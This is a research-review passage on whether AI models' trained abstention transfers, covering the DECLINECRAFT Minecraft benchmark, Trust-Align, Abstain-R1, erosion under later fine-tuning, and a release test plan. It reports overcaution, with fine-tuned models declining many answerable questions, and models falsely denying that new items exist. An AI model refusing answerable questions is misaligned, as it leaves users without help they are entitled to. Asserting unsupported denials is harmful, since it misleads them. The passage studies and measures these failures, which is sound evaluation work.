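*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on questions about Minecraft, a video game that keeps gaining new items. The documents came from a March 2025 copy of a fan-written encyclopedia, which contained answers to 700 of the 1,000 questions. The other 300, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives, were about later additions to the game. Models could answer from five retrieved passages or from memory.

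The test included three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. Two are versions of Trust-Align, which uses preference optimization to train a model to answer only from documents. The third is *Abstain-R1*, which comes with its own prompt. The attempt rates in the first and third rows can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Attempted, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Accuracy, answerable |
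|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 36% | 49% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 44% | 89% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 57% | 58% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 43% | 90% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Abstain-R1's prompt | 76% | 76% | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 73% | 88% | 45% |

Thakur and colleagues compared these models with 40 other configurations (27 models, with reasoning on or off). For each share of answerable questions attempted, they found the highest abstention rate on unanswerable questions among configurations that attempted at least that share. The fine-tuned models were on or near this frontier. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, abstained as often as Abstain-R1 on unanswerable questions and attempted slightly more of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the frontier but not beyond it.

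Fine-tuning with Trust-Align raised the 3B model's abstention rate by about 54 percentage points on both unanswerable and answerable questions. The fine-tuned model declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The original model's accuracy on those 395 was 43%, not much below its 49% on all 700. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuned model hardly singled out the questions that the original found difficult.

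The conclusion is less fair to Abstain-R1. Much of its caution comes from its prompt, but when both models use that prompt, training raises abstention on unanswerable questions by 12 points and lowers attempts on answerable ones by only 3. Training therefore makes the 3B model better at selecting which questions to answer, bringing it level with much larger models. This gives some support to the *Abstain-R1* paper's claim that the model's abstention carries over to new domains, although its overall accuracy was still below that of the original model with the standard prompt.

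Neither method was designed for this test. Trust-Align trained models to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if the model could answer without them, and Abstain-R1 used no documents in training. The results therefore measure transfer, which matters to a developer who puts such a model into a new product.

Some replies in the test also denied that the item in question existed, which a careless grader would count as abstention. Asked about copper horse armor, for example, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists and that it would therefore give no protection. The model had no grounds for this, since the item could have appeared after its training. Such denials made up 32% of replies to the unanswerable questions when no documents were provided and 14% when they were.

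Small changes to the search can also affect abstention. When models could request up to two more rounds of passages, average abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 56% to 46%, while accuracy on answerable ones rose by less than one percentage point. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it found a page on the Magma Cube and treated the two as the same.

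### Why a trained judgment may not transfer

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared three ways of using Qwen2.5 7B to judge whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They used four datasets, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and tested every version on all four. The first method was LoRA fine-tuning, and the second trained a small network that edits the model's hidden states. The third, which required no training, took the difference between the average hidden states for answerable and unanswerable questions and measured how far each new question's hidden state lay in that direction.

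| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 71% | 71% |
| LoRA | 91% | 69% |
| Trained editing network | 84% | 68% |
| Fixed direction | 83% | 80% |

Both trained methods did better than the prompt on the dataset they were trained on, but slightly worse than it on the others. In one case, a model trained with LoRA classified 99.7% of questions correctly on its training dataset but 56.5% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The model had probably learned features of the training dataset that helped only there. The same pattern appeared in three other models.

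The fixed direction had an advantage, though, because Luo and colleagues moved its cut-off for each new dataset to the median score of that dataset's unlabelled questions. This works well when half the questions are answerable, as they were here. The trained methods got no such adjustment, so some of their loss may come from a badly placed cut-off. Similarly, RLCR's confidence became less accurate on new datasets but still ranked answers almost as well as before. A developer doesn't know in advance what share of users' questions will be answerable, so a cut-off at the median could be far off.

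### Does abstention survive later training?

A company may take a model that abstains well and fine-tune it on its own data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning weakened abstention. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), Shi, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary HotpotQA answers, and the model then abstained much less reliably on questions with false premises.

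Two results suggest that the fine-tuned model still had the information it needed to recognise unanswerable questions. Its abstention recovered sharply after only 60 training steps on relabelled questions, and a probe fitted to the original model's hidden states still separated answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the fine-tuned model's hidden states.

The recovery is less impressive than it seems. Shi and colleagues measure abstention partly by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that always abstains gets an F1 of 67. On FalseQA, their test of false premises, relabelling raised F1 from 57 to 69. But the gap between the model's abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions fell from 23 to 21 points, so it abstained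 more often without getting better at telling the two apart. On two other tests the gap widened, in one case from 17 to 32 points.

Relabelling also lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 30.7% to 27.1%, while Shi and colleagues' own method kept it at 30.3%. Their method finds neurons that matter for abstention but little for the new task, restores the values they had before fine-tuning, and adjusts them to fit the rest of the model. It also widened the gap on four of the five tests.

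These experiments tested an ordinary chat model, without special abstention training, on questions that nobody can answer. They show that later training can undo abstention, but a developer still has to measure how much of it remains in a particular model.

### A minimum test plan

Each test should change only one thing and include both the original model and the trained one. Otherwise, a poor result could have several causes.

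| What changes | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Subject | Open questions on a subject absent from training |
| Format | The same questions with and without answer options |
| Documents | The same questions with none, only irrelevant ones, and one useful one |
| Language | Translations of the same questions |
| Conversation | The same questions after several turns on another topic |
| Later training | All of these tests again after every further fine-tuning |

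Transfer between languages needs its own test, even when a paper uses several languages. Zhou and colleagues used Chinese questions for Qwen and English ones for Llama, so we can't tell from their results whether abstention learned in one language carries over to another.

About 500 questions per test are enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within 4 or 5 percentage points. The developer should record the three rates, make the model answer the questions it declined, and count unsupported denials as wrong answers. The prompts and search settings should match those of the finished product.

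The answer threshold then gives two reasons to stop a release:

- **The answers the model gives are correct less often than the threshold.** It would score higher on that test by never answering.
- **The answers it withholds are correct more often than the threshold.** It would score higher by answering all the questions it declined.

At L = 3, where the threshold is 75%, RLKF fails the first check on ARC-Challenge because only 58% of its answers were correct. R-Tuning passes that check, with 84% correct, but fails the second because the original model had correctly answered at least 79% of the questions R-Tuning declined. Counting this as a failure assumes that the trained model could still answer those questions, which could be tested by forcing it to answer them.

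The model should also not be released if it gives more wrong answers than the original model, or if its coverage is much lower and its remaining answers are no more accurate.

The developer should apply these rules to each test separately. R-Tuning scored higher than the prompted model at L = 1 on all three sets of open questions, so a developer who left out multiple-choice questions would have approved it. If the model fails a test, the developer can add that kind of question to the training data or keep the model out of products that need it. A format added to the training data has to be replaced in the test plan with a new one, since it is no longer absent from training.
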